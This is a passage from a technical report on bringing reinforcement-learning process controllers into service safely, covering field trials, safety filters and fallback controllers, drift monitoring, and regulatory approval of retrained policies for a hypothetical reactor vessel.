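The TCV and tearing experiments both appeared in *Nature*, a peer-reviewed journal, and provide clearer evidence. Degrave and colleagues state that they kept the network's weights fixed after training, and they removed the random variation used for exploration. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the policy at a preset time. The policy then controlled all 19 coils directly, without first operating within narrow limits.

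In the basic test, the policy ran for about 0.9 seconds and made about 9,000 decisions. The average error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, against targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Before an experiment with external heating, the team ran the same controller without heating. It performed similarly in the two runs up to the point where heating began. The team had also trained the policy to avoid conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The vessel's owner could do the same by penalising the policy for letting the vessel get cold enough for feed to build up.

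Seo and colleagues trained their policies on a model built from earlier DIII-D experiments, then converted them to code for the machine's control system. They describe no learning during the runs. They compared three policies that differed in how much predicted risk of tearing they would accept. The most cautious policy failed at the minimum beam power, while the other two kept the plasma going until the planned end. Before learned control began, all but one of the session's runs had disrupted. Afterwards, two runs disrupted, one of them following an unrelated loss of control of the plasma current. The runs were not in random order, so other changes during the session may explain part of the improvement.

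Next Step Fusion is the company behind the controller in the later magnetic tests on DIII-D. Its chief executive told the trade publication NS Energy that nine runs had been successful but that the company would not claim an improvement before peer review.

In August, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that a simulator-trained policy had taken over and held the plasma steady in more than ten runs. In seven runs that the team selected as representative, the policy was about as accurate as PID, with typical errors of 1–5 millimetres, and used less coil effort. The team added a simple integral term outside the network to correct for differences between the simulator and the machine, and left online identification of the plasma's response for later work. Ten runs without a failure are still consistent,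 at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 26% per run.

Fusion researchers can move to full control so quickly partly because their runs are short and they often lose the plasma anyway. In one recent period, 95 of 251 runs on EXL-50U ended in a disruption. A chemical plant could not accept a learned controller if runs failed that often, so the fusion results are better evidence that simulator training can carry over to a real machine than a guide to commissioning a controller in such a plant.

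### A cooling system that kept learning

Luo and colleagues retrained their controller daily during operation, using all the data collected so far. Every five minutes, it chose settings for the equipment that chills a building's water, such as temperature targets and the number of pumps, and 5% of its actions were exploratory. At the same rate, the vessel's controller would take 72 exploratory actions a day.

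The trial ran for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, homes and a clinic. The learned controller and the existing one ran on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learned controller saved about 9% of energy use at one site and 13% at the other. The team worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, and Trane supplied the existing controller, so these are also company figures.

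The trial also shows why exploration can help. The existing controller followed fixed rules, and models trained on its records often failed to capture any effect of the actions. Training only on the learned controller's data worked better, even though there was about a tenth as much of it. Random movements in Google's data centre had helped for a similar reason.

The controller's savings grew during the trial, but learning may not have caused the improvement, because the team was also fixing software and adjusting the limits, and the weather was changing. The result describes a series of policies, each used for one day. If the trial had counted demands on a trip instead, a day with none would have supported an upper bound no lower than three demands a day for that day's policy.

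Daily learning was tolerable because the building's management system checked each action and small violations of some limits were acceptable. Both controllers stayed within these limits at about the same rate. Briefly uncomfortable air is a much smaller risk than a runaway reaction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

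### Gaps in the published record

Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that Purdue University engineers adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor, remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the US. Conventional software can also adjust power remotely and automatically, so the demonstration should not count as a test of reinforcement learning without evidence that a learned policy chose the adjustments.

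In the industrial and fusion cases, engineers trained the policies away from the live plant and kept conventional controls available. The two chemical and gas plants also kept their interlocks. The clearest case of continued learning comes from building cooling, where mistakes did little harm. This fits the view that a frozen policy is easier to bring into service than one that keeps learning, but it may also reflect what plant owners were willing to try.

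The lack of published accidents is weak evidence that such controllers are safe. If 20 companies each test one, half of the trials fail, and only the successful companies issue a press release, the public sees the same record as if ten companies had tried and all had succeeded. The fusion papers do report failures, including the disruption at the minimum beam power and the plasma that moved towards the wall, but the accounts of the two industrial plants report none.

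A trial can also end without an accident because the protection worked. If the vessel's trip stopped the feed five times in a month, the owner could truthfully report no accidents that month, although the policy had caused demands at 600 times the permitted rate. The published accounts of the distillation column and the gas plant do not include the number of interlock activations or operator takeovers. A buyer should ask the supplier for both numbers, along with how many trials it started, how many hours each version ran, and why any trial ended early.

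## Building limits around a controller that keeps learning

The evidence from simulation and commissioning applies to one frozen policy. If the vessel's controller keeps learning, its owner needs a safety claim that holds however the policy changes. The main way to get one is to put a fixed mechanism between the policy and the valve, then test that mechanism and prove it safe. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) list no built-in safety guarantee for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the plant. They describe safety filters as independent of the policy whose actions they check.

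Engineers can test a mechanism that limits a learning controller by replacing the controller's policy with a program that sends the worst signals it can find, such as a command to close a valve, a frozen value or swings timed to build up. Uneventful operation is much weaker evidence that the mechanism works, because a mechanism that never had to act in 30 years was not tested in that time.

### Limits on the signal

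The simplest mechanism keeps the narrow limits from commissioning in place permanently, so that a PID loop sets the valve and the learned policy may add or subtract at most L points. With the simplified loop u = 5x, the vessel follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.05xₜ − b(5xₜ + vₜ) + wₜ, with |vₜ| ≤ L and |wₜ| ≤ 0.2

where v is the learned signal, w the disturbance and b the cooling effect of one point of valve opening. Whatever the policy does, the deviation eventually stays within about

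(bL + 0.2) / (5b − 0.05)

For L = 2, this is 1.5 kelvin in a clean vessel (b = 0.05) and 1.75 kelvin with the worst fouling in the operating envelope (b = 0.0425). For L = 10, the corresponding values are 3.5 and 3.8 kelvin. The owner can therefore choose how much freedom to allow without knowing anything about the network, but still needs separate protection against overcooling.

A limit on the rate of change prevents sudden jumps, but it should apply only to the learned signal. Suppose a clean vessel is 5 kelvin above target and the valve is 10 points below its usual opening. If the valve could open by only one point a minute, the temperature would reach the trip limit of 10 kelvin above target in eight minutes. A PID loop that could open the valve at once would avoid this.

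*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025), a nuclear study listed by Idaho National Laboratory, tests a similar arrangement. The learned policy adds a feedforward signal, an early correction for a coming change, to the PID loops that control a steam generator's outlet temperature. The researchers tested power changes of 9% to 15% a minute and found that each policy decision took about a millisecond. The controller performed well when the learned signal disappeared, but less well when the signal stuck at one value. In both cases, the PID control kept the plant stable and eventually returned it to a steady state.

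If the policy's signal is lost, the PID loop still works as designed, but a stuck signal keeps adjusting the plant after the reason for the correction has gone. In the clean vessel, a signal stuck at −2 points would hold the temperature 0.5 kelvin above target until the PID loop's integral term removed the error. A counter that the policy's computer must advance every minute would reveal a crashed program but not a working one that keeps sending the same wrong value, so the limit on the signal's size still matters.

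### Switching to a trusted controller

A small limit on the policy's control also limits how much it can improve performance. The Simplex architecture instead gives the policy full control until the plant approaches a state from which a simpler controller might not recover. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, a fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. Only the fallback and the decision module have to be trusted.

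Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one for a real inverted pendulum controlled by a small frozen network. They estimated the set of states from which the fallback could recover as

xᵀPx < 1

where x holds the pendulum's angles and speeds, and P is a matrix that fixes the size and shape of the set. The fallback takes over when the value reaches 1 and keeps control until it drops below 0.1. The gap prevents rapid switching, which could itself make the system unstable. The monitor also switches if the network's output arrives late.

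Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires checking the predicted next state, because one bad action could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. They omitted this check to save computing time. In 10,000 samples, the slowest passage through the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. They never saw a single action make recovery impossible in their experiments.

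For the vessel, switching to the fallback earlier can replace the missing check. Suppose the policy can close the valve by 20 points from its usual opening. In the clean vessel, one such action and a bad disturbance raise a deviation of x to 1.05x + 1.2 kelvin, so the fallback must take over by the time the deviation reaches 8.4 kelvin to keep the vessel below the trip's limit. In the badly fouled vessel described earlier (b = 0.02), the fallback can recover only from deviations below 4 kelvin, so it must take over by 3.2 kelvin.

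*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applied this approach to a controller that kept learning on a real four-legged robot. The learner operates inside an inner region, and a model-based fallback takes over at the region's edge. The buffer between this edge and the true safety limit allows for computing and motor delays. When the fallback takes over, it uses the latest measurements to update its model and recalculate its actions.

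The robot's policy trained in a simulator at a commanded speed of 0.6 metres a second, then learned on the real robot at 0.35. Mao and colleagues report that it learned to stay safe within 20 episodes of 15 seconds. With the fallback active, the robot also withstood kicks, side pushes and sudden loads of about 4 pounds. These results are encouraging, but five minutes of learning is very little evidence. Even if 20 independent episodes had passed without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 14% per episode at 95% confidence.

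*Real-DRL* also made a wider comparison on a simulated course with uneven ground and ice. Two other safe-learning controllers and two earlier fallback designs fell or hit something. *Real-DRL*'s controller finished in 45 seconds, against 56 for its fallback alone, and used 19% less energy. The failures of the earlier fallback designs matter most to the vessel's owner, because a fallback based on a poor model of the plant may not return the vessel to a safe state.

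### Shields and barrier functions

A shield enforces a formal specification, a rule written precisely enough for a program to process. The rule might be that the vessel never goes more than 10 kelvin above target. A program starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes those from which even the best action could break it. In the badly fouled vessel, opening the valve by the full 20 extra points gives a next deviation of at most

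1.05x − 0.02 × 20 + 0.2 = 1.05x − 0.2

To keep the next state below 10 kelvin, x can be at most 9.71. The next state must then also be below 9.71, which lowers the limit to 9.44, and repeating this step brings it down to 4. From any higher starting point, a run of bad disturbances could eventually push x above 10 kelvin even with full cooling.

During operation, the shield predicts the next state under the proposed action and replaces the action if that state is outside the remaining set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies this test with a neural network that marks the set, but its proof requires a known model of the plant.

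Shields can also enforce rules about time, such as stopping the feed once the vessel has been more than 2 kelvin too cold for ten minutes. The program does this by adding a timer to the state, but every added variable multiplies the number of states.

A control barrier function avoids checking every state one by one. Like the barrier certificates that can prove a frozen network safe, it separates safe states from unsafe ones, but here a filter uses it to correct commands. Let h be positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

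h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(xₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

so the plant may use up at most a fraction α of its remaining margin in one step. Of all the commands that satisfy this, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal u_p:

minimise (u − u_p)² subject to the inequality above

For the vessel, we can use α = 0.2 and h(x) = 8 − x, which keeps the temperature at least 2 kelvin below the trip's limit. Suppose the vessel is 6 kelvin too hot and the policy proposes a valve opening of 36%, 4 points below the usual 40%.

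1. The margin h is 2, so it must be at least 1.6 a minute later. The next deviation may be at most 6.4 kelvin.
2. With the worst disturbance and the worst fouling in the envelope, the next deviation is 1.05 × 6 + 0.2 − 0.0425u, or 6.5 − 0.0425u.
3. The valve must therefore open by at least 0.1/0.0425, or about 2.4 extra points.
4. The filter changes the command from 36% to 42.4%. It would have left a command of 45% alone.

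At 8 kelvin, the inequality requires 14 extra points from the valve, which has 20 available. This check is essential because, according to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difficulty is finding a function whose safe set the plant can stay inside with its limited inputs.

The filter can also change the plant's behaviour in unwanted ways. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn of repeating oscillations, unbounded trajectories and new resting points. In our vessel, for example, if the policy never asks for extra cooling, fouling is at the envelope's edge and there are no disturbances, the filter alone holds the temperature about 7 kelvin above target. That meets the filter's requirement but is much too hot.

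In Park's simulated nuclear reactor, a barrier filter intervened in fewer than 2% of steps during steady operation and about 15% during fast changes. Park made a PID loop 2.5 times as aggressive and relied on the filter to contain overshoot. In a test with 20% steps in power demand, the combined controller's accumulated error was about a quarter of the ordinary PID loop's, but its peak error was higher, at 40.4% compared with 16.2%. The smallest margin against a boiling crisis at the fuel also fell from 2.58 to 2.15, still above the minimum of 1.3. Park cites this margin to confirm that there were no safety violations, but the filter was also meant to limit cladding temperature and the rate of power change.

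### Keeping a recovery path open

Barrier filters can be stricter than necessary because they judge an action by its effect on the next step. A predictive safety filter allows any action after which the plant can still get back to safety. At each step it looks for a sequence of commands that satisfies

- the first command is as close as possible to the policy's proposal
- the predicted plant stays within its limits throughout
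- the last predicted state lies in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the plant safe from then on

The filter applies only the first command of its plan, then plans again from the new measurements. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the filter can't find a new plan, it continues with the last valid one.

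Suppose the vessel is again 6 kelvin too hot, and the policy proposes no extra cooling for the next minute. The terminal set is everything within 2 kelvin of target, where the PID loop can hold the vessel despite the allowed fouling and disturbances. In the worst case, the vessel warms to 6.5 kelvin above target, and full cooling then needs 11 minutes to bring it back into the terminal set. A filter that plans 15 minutes ahead therefore accepts the proposal, although the barrier filter would have corrected it. A filter that plans eight minutes ahead changes the command because it can't find a path back to the terminal set in that time.

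This freedom requires more computing during operation. Schoellig and colleagues note that the planning problem is straightforward for linear plants with simple limits but much harder for nonlinear ones. The vessel has a minute for each calculation, but the filter must still have a safe command ready if the calculation runs late. Checking the path only at selected times can also miss a short violation between them. *SAFTER* (2026) tests its recovery path at a finite number of points and guarantees the safety conditions only "whenever feasible".

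### Learning inside a certified region

The filters described so far rely on a model that engineers supply. Other methods use data from the plant to enlarge the region in which learning is allowed. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues in 2015, does this for controller settings. It starts with a setting known to be safe and tries another only if its estimated safety score, minus a margin for uncertainty, stays above a threshold:

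μ(k) − βσ(k) ≥ threshold

Here k is the setting, μ the estimated score, σ its uncertainty, and β the caution factor. The original method also assumes a limit on how fast the score can change with the setting.

Suppose engineers tune the gain k in the vessel's rule u = kx and, for each setting, measure the margin by which the temperature stays below the trip's limit. At k = 5 the margin is 6 kelvin, and they require at least 1. If the margin can change by at most 2 kelvin per unit of k, every gain from 2.5 to 7.5 is safe to try, ignoring measurement noise. If a trial at 7.5 gives a margin of 5 kelvin, the safe range extends to 9.5. Both ranges depend on the assumed maximum of 2 kelvin per unit. In the clean vessel, deviations grow by themselves when k is below 1, so the margin could drop far more steeply there than the tests near k = 5 suggest.

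Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues extended this idea from settings to states of the plant in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their program learns a statistical model of the plant, including its uncertainty. It certifies a region where a Lyapunov function decreases under every model that still fits the data, and explores only inside that region. The region can grow as the data reduce the uncertainty. They demonstrated the method by training a neural-network policy for a simulated pendulum, which never fell.

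In the vessel, data might narrow the possible values of b from 0.02–0.05 to 0.0425–0.05. The region from which full cooling is certain to recover would then grow from 4 to 13 kelvin above target, although the owner would still limit the policy to well below 10. But if the jacket later fouls, data from the clean vessel no longer describe it, and the certified region is too large. The program has to discard old data, allow for change, or shrink the region until it has fresh evidence.

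### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees depend on conditions outside the policy. For the vessel, they could fail in several ways:

| Condition | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model's error stays within a known bound | Bad fouling lowers b to 0.02. At 8 kelvin the barrier filter orders 14 extra points, but the temperature can still rise |
| The sensors work | A thermometer reads 3 kelvin low, so the filter may let the vessel reach 11 kelvin, past the trip's limit |
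| The valve has enough power | With b at 0.02, even 20 extra points cannot hold the vessel at 8 kelvin against the worst disturbance |
| The fallback can recover from the present state | The policy hands over the badly fouled vessel at 5 kelvin, but recovery is certain only from below 4 |

The barrier filter can tolerate a modest model error. If the error adds at most δ kelvin a minute beyond what the filter allowed for, the temperature can exceed the filter's limit by at most δ/α. With α = 0.2 per minute, an error of 0.1 kelvin a minute leads to an overshoot of at most 0.5 kelvin. Because the filter's limit is 2 kelvin below the trip's, the temperature would still stay below the trip's limit, provided the valve can supply the required cooling.

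Mao and colleagues likewise assume a bounded difference between the plant and its model when they prove their fallback safe. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in unpredictable surroundings, so they add a program that estimates the difference and tries to compensate. This can help, but the estimate also depends on measurements and can be wrong.

Some filters are neural networks. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method for plants with many variables that trains a filter to imitate an ideal one. It states that its proof does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, because the learned filter is only an approximation. If such a filter kept learning during operation, the owner would have to justify two changing networks. Freezing the filter avoids this, but the owner still has to test the frozen version or prove it safe.

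### When the learner relies on the filter

A filter that corrects a policy's unsafe proposals can also keep the policy from learning to avoid them. In the worked example, proposals of 36%, 40% and 42% all become 42.4%, so all three lead to the same temperature and reward, and training does not favor 42% over 36%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". If someone switches off the filter, a proposal of 36% reaches the valve uncorrected.

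Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured an extreme case of dependence on a safety filter, using simulated robots that had to avoid one another. Robots trained by a standard learning program with a barrier filter collided in 98% of episodes without it. The researchers then trained policies only on the filter's corrected actions and on its outputs in artificial near-collisions. Policies that received only nearby information had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter, but those that received information about the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

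Such dependence does not always develop. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), researchers trained ten policies for each set-up in simulation, with a backup controller that corrected unsafe actions. These are the average success rates for one of the training algorithms:

| Task and training | Success with the backup | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
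| Pendulum, no penalty for interventions | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking in two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| The same, with a penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking in three dimensions, with a penalty | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it, and the result varied with the random seed. Another approach, used by Mao and colleagues, is to store the fallback's actions as training examples for the controller. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the fallback rarely had to act after 50 episodes.

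A controller's dependence on its safety filter may be harmless if the filter always stays in place, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) assumes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller learning behind a suitable filter can still reach the best safe performance. Filters therefore don't necessarily make policies worse, but the proof assumes an ideal filter that never lets the plant leave the safe set.

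The vessel's owner should treat the policy and filter as one controller. If the filter stops, the policy should disengage automatically. The controller also needs new tests whenever the filter changes, because the policy learned with the old one. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation. The log should record how often the filter intervenes and by how much, since a worsening policy may otherwise go unnoticed.

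### More demands on the same trip

A filter that works perfectly can still leave the vessel less safe than before. Suppose the policy earns a reward for saving coolant and learns to leave most of the cooling to the filter. The vessel then runs 7 kelvin above target without breaking the filter's rule. If a fault returns the valve to its usual opening, the temperature reaches the trip's limit in about seven minutes, compared with 47 minutes from 1 kelvin above target. A 20-minute fault would therefore cause a demand on the trip only in the hotter vessel.

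If such faults happen 0.9 times a year, they raise the demand rate on the trip from the permitted 0.1 a year to 1. The trip is as reliable as before, but accidents become ten times as frequent, about one every 1,000 years instead of one every 10,000.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise the same concern in their turbine-maintenance example, where they call it a key safety principle that reactor protection systems "are not unduly stressed".

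Demands are too rare to give early warning of such a change. The owner can instead track how often the temperature passes 5 kelvin, the average temperature, and the number of filter interventions. If any of these rises above a preset limit, the learning should stop and the PID loop should take over. Freezing the latest policy would not be enough, because that policy may have caused the rise.

These accident rates also depend on the trip having its own sensors. Suppose the policy, the filter and the trip all read the same thermometer, and that 5% of demands happen because it reads too low. The trip would miss all of those as well as 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Its probability of failure on demand would be about

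0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

Even if the trip is needed only once every ten years on average, an accident would be expected about every 200 years. The trip therefore needs its own thermometer, wiring and power supply, and preferably a different type of sensor from the controller's, so that a single fault is unlikely to affect both the trip and the controller.

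## Approving changes after start-up

The vessel's owner will eventually want a better policy than the one installed at start-up. The jacket may foul, a supplier may change the feed, or a later simulation may reveal a previously unknown failure. Retraining in batches can produce a new policy while the installed one stays frozen.

A procedure that works for one approval may not work for twelve. Small losses can build up from version to version, and each test is another chance for a bad policy to pass. A new version also has no record of trouble-free running when it takes over.

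### One update from start to finish

For the vessel, an update could go like this:

1. An alarm, a scheduled date or a planned change to the plant triggers the work.
2. Engineers check the new plant records. They remove periods with a faulty thermometer and confirm that the valve moved enough to show its effect on the temperature.
3. They bring the simulator up to date, retrain a copy of the policy in it, and save the data, training code and random seed so that somebody else can repeat the run.
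4. They run regression tests, which repeat the scenarios that earlier versions had to pass, including every failure that an earlier update repaired.
5. They run the new version and the current one through fresh simulated shifts and compare the results.
6. The new version goes through the commissioning stages, from shadow mode upwards.
7. The current version stays on the control computer so that operators can return to it.

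CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. If the vessel's last four months were all warm, a policy trained mainly on those months may respond badly to cold cooling water. Older records can restore the balance, but records from before a pump replacement reflect how the plant behaved with the old pump.

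The comparison in step 5 is far more sensitive if both versions face the same disturbances. Suppose each version runs through 10 million simulated shifts, and the current version fails 1,000 times and the new one 1,050 times. If engineers simulated different shifts for each version, the difference of 50 would have a standard error of about 45 and could easily be due to chance. With identical shifts, both versions might fail together in 950 of them. The current version would then fail alone in 50 shifts and the new one in 100, so the standard error would fall to √150, or about 12, and the new version would be clearly worse. If each shift takes one second to simulate, both sets of simulations take a little over two days on 100 processors.

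Returning to the previous version can be unsafe. If engineers updated the policy because of fouling, the old version no longer suits the plant. They should rerun the old version in the updated simulator before relying on it, and if it fails there, the PID loop is the only fallback. They should also decide before the release which events will make them revert the update.

### Noticing that the plant has changed

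CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest automated, continuous monitoring for drift. One standard method adds up small prediction errors until they become too large to be chance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

Here e is the measured temperature minus the simulator's prediction one minute ahead, k is an allowance for ordinary noise, and h is the alarm threshold. Suppose the errors are independent and vary by about 0.2 kelvin. With k = 0.025 and h = 8, false alarms occur less than once a year, but a persistent error of 0.05 kelvin triggers the alarm after about five hours.

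The method is fast because every minute of operation supplies evidence, but almost none of that evidence concerns rare hazards. If the vessel's demand rate rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 a year, there would still be a 37% chance of a year without a demand. Similarly, a new supplier's feed might make a runaway from a cold vessel more violent. If the vessel gets cold enough for that once in five years on average, a year of monitoring has only an 18% chance of including such an event, and temperatures in ordinary operation may show no problem all year.

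Before making a known change, such as using a new feed or a different pump, the owner should simulate its rare consequences without waiting for an alarm. If an alarm does occur, the owner should diagnose the cause before anyone retrains the policy. A failing thermometer also produces prediction errors, and a policy retrained on its readings would learn to run the vessel at the wrong temperature.

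### Rules that allow planned changes

Process plants already have a procedure for approving changes, called management of change. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule for highly hazardous chemicals requires a written procedure for changes to equipment, chemicals, technology or operating procedures. The company must set out the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and who must authorise it, and train the people it affects. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification.

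A replacement in kind, such as a new pump of the same model, should do what the old part did. A retrained network does not qualify, because it is meant to make the valve behave differently. A busy engineer might still treat it as a replacement in kind because it has the same inputs, outputs and file size as the old network.

Management of change works well when people can examine changes one at a time. Reviewers could do this for three new policies a year, but with a new policy every day they could do little more than sign. With a pre-approved change plan, reviewers make most of their judgements earlier, when they approve a description of which changes engineers may make and how the engineers will test each one.

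The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) allows for such plans. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after such a modification, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

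Under these articles, retraining the vessel's policy every four months would not be a substantial modification if the first assessment covered it. Letting the policy take over start-up, which the assessment had excluded, would change the policy's purpose and require a new assessment. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. If the plant's owner makes a substantial modification to a supplier's system, the owner becomes the system's provider under Article 25 and takes on a provider's duties.

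The Act therefore doesn't prohibit online learning either. But the provider has to determine beforehand how both the algorithm and its performance will change, which is difficult for policies nobody has seen. The provider could more easily guarantee that the learned signal will never move the valve by more than two points than guarantee how well the policy will control the temperature. It is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret the exemption.

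It is also unclear whether the vessel's controller would count as high-risk. That may depend on whether it is a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows that term. Its recitals exclude systems that their provider intends solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation. A supplier could describe the coolant controller that way while the owner relies on it in the safety case to keep demands below 0.1 a year. Whoever approves the controller should make sure that the supplier's description and the safety case agree.

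The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use and on 2 August 2028 for those under product regulation, according to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving such changes, which it uses for medical devices. Historically it approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed that a manufacturer describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective. US law has expressly allowed such plans, called predetermined change control plans, since December 2022. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan should contain a description of the planned modifications,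 a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that stays within an accepted plan does not need a new application for those changes.

A plant could use a plan with almost the same structure, but it couldn't rely on the same kind of evidence. Many AI-based devices classify scans or blood samples, so a manufacturer can test a new version on thousands of stored cases with known answers. The vessel's records can't be used this way, because a different policy would have produced different temperatures. Demands on the trip are also far rarer than missed diagnoses. The FDA's acceptance covers a product for many hospitals, while the vessel's plan would depend on one plant's trip, piping and feed.

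### A change plan for the vessel

| Part of the plan | What it could contain |
|---|---|
| Changes it allows | New weights for the same network, trained with the same reward |
| Changes that need a full review | New inputs, a different reward or network design, a wider valve range or operating envelope, and any change to the safety filter or trip |
| Timing | At most one new version every four months |
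| Data | Rules for rejecting faulty records, and a minimum share of records from each season |
| Tests | All regression scenarios, then fresh simulated shifts that no engineer has used for training or repairs |
| Comparison | The original version and every version approved since |
| Chance of error | At most 5% in total that a harmful version passes, over 12 updates |
| Release and return | Repeat the commissioning stages, and go back to PID after any demand |
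| Expiry | After 12 updates or four years, whichever comes first |

The plan also has to stay fixed. If engineers can loosen a limit whenever a promising policy fails to meet it, the reviewers' approval provides little assurance.

### How approved updates can add up to a decline

Suppose the plan compared each new version only with the one before and accepted it if it was at most 5% worse. That sounds strict, since engineers can barely measure such a difference. But after 12 updates the demand rate could have grown by a factor of

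1.05¹² = 1.80

If the first version caused 0.06 demands a year, its successor would cause 0.108. That would put the vessel over its limit of 0.1, even though every update had followed the rules.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the latest approved one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for updates to diagnostic software. They simulated manufacturers that kept proposing new classifiers. To pass a comparison, a new version had to be better on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy ones it clears), and at most five percentage points worse on the other. These are the average sensitivities of the last approved version under four approval rules:

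| Approval rule | Proposals get slowly worse | Proposals improve, then repeatedly fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the first version | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit the total chance of error | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing each new version with the latest approved one let the software gradually get worse in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented that but worked poorly in the second simulation, because once the software had improved, later versions could lose much of the gain and still beat the original. Only the rule that used all approved versions did well in both simulations.

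For the vessel, the comparison with the original version is still the more important one, because the owner showed that the original met the accident target. Comparisons with later versions protect improvements that the owner may have come to depend on, for instance by running at a higher feed rate. The plan should also include an absolute pass mark, because it stays the same however many times the controller changes.

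Even a good comparison sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing its test, and 12 harmful updates face independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Most updates will probably not be harmful, so the real chance should be lower, but the owner can't know by how much.

### Error budgets, fresh data and early looks

The owner can cap the chance that any harmful update passes during the whole series and divide that total equally among the tests. With a 5% cap and 12 updates, each test may have a false-pass rate of 0.42%. The cap holds even if the tests are not independent. To support the vessel's limit of about one demand in 11,000 shifts, a single test with a 5% false-pass rate needs about 33,000 simulated shifts without a failure. At 0.42%, it needs about 60,000, which is less than twice as many for a rate 12 times lower.

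If the number of updates is unlimited, the error rate allowed for each test has to shrink over time to keep the total within a fixed budget. If each update gets half the error rate of the one before, starting at 2.5%, the total never exceeds 5%, but the twelfth test needs about 124,000 clean shifts. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so a test's share returns to the budget once the test leaves the window. The guarantee then covers any one window, not the controller's whole life. They also suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The vessel's plan expires after four years for a similar reason.

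Strict approval delays improvements. In another simulation from the same study, the software improved as data accumulated. Its average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.83 under the strict rule, 0.92 under a rule that approved every update, and 0.57 with no updates. By the end, sensitivity was nearly the same under both rules. A delay matters little to the vessel's owner as long as the current version still controls the temperature well.

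An error budget works only if the test data are fresh. Engineers who retrain a policy until it passes a known set of shifts are partly training it on the test. The test procedure of Jang and colleagues also requires that the scenarios used for final safety labels be separate from those used to search for failures, and its guarantee fails if engineers reuse them. If engineers test 20 harmful candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plan should therefore count every candidate that reaches the final test, including those that fail it.

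Early looks use up the budget too, because stopping a conventional test as soon as it passes raises its real error rate. Feng and colleagues plan a limited number of early looks and divide each test's error rate among them. A likelihood-ratio test can be anytime-valid, which allows a look after every run. To show that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shifts, engineers start with a score of 1 and multiply it after each shift by

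- (1 − 0.00005) / (1 − 0.0001) if the shift is clean
- 0.00005 / 0.0001, or one half, if it fails

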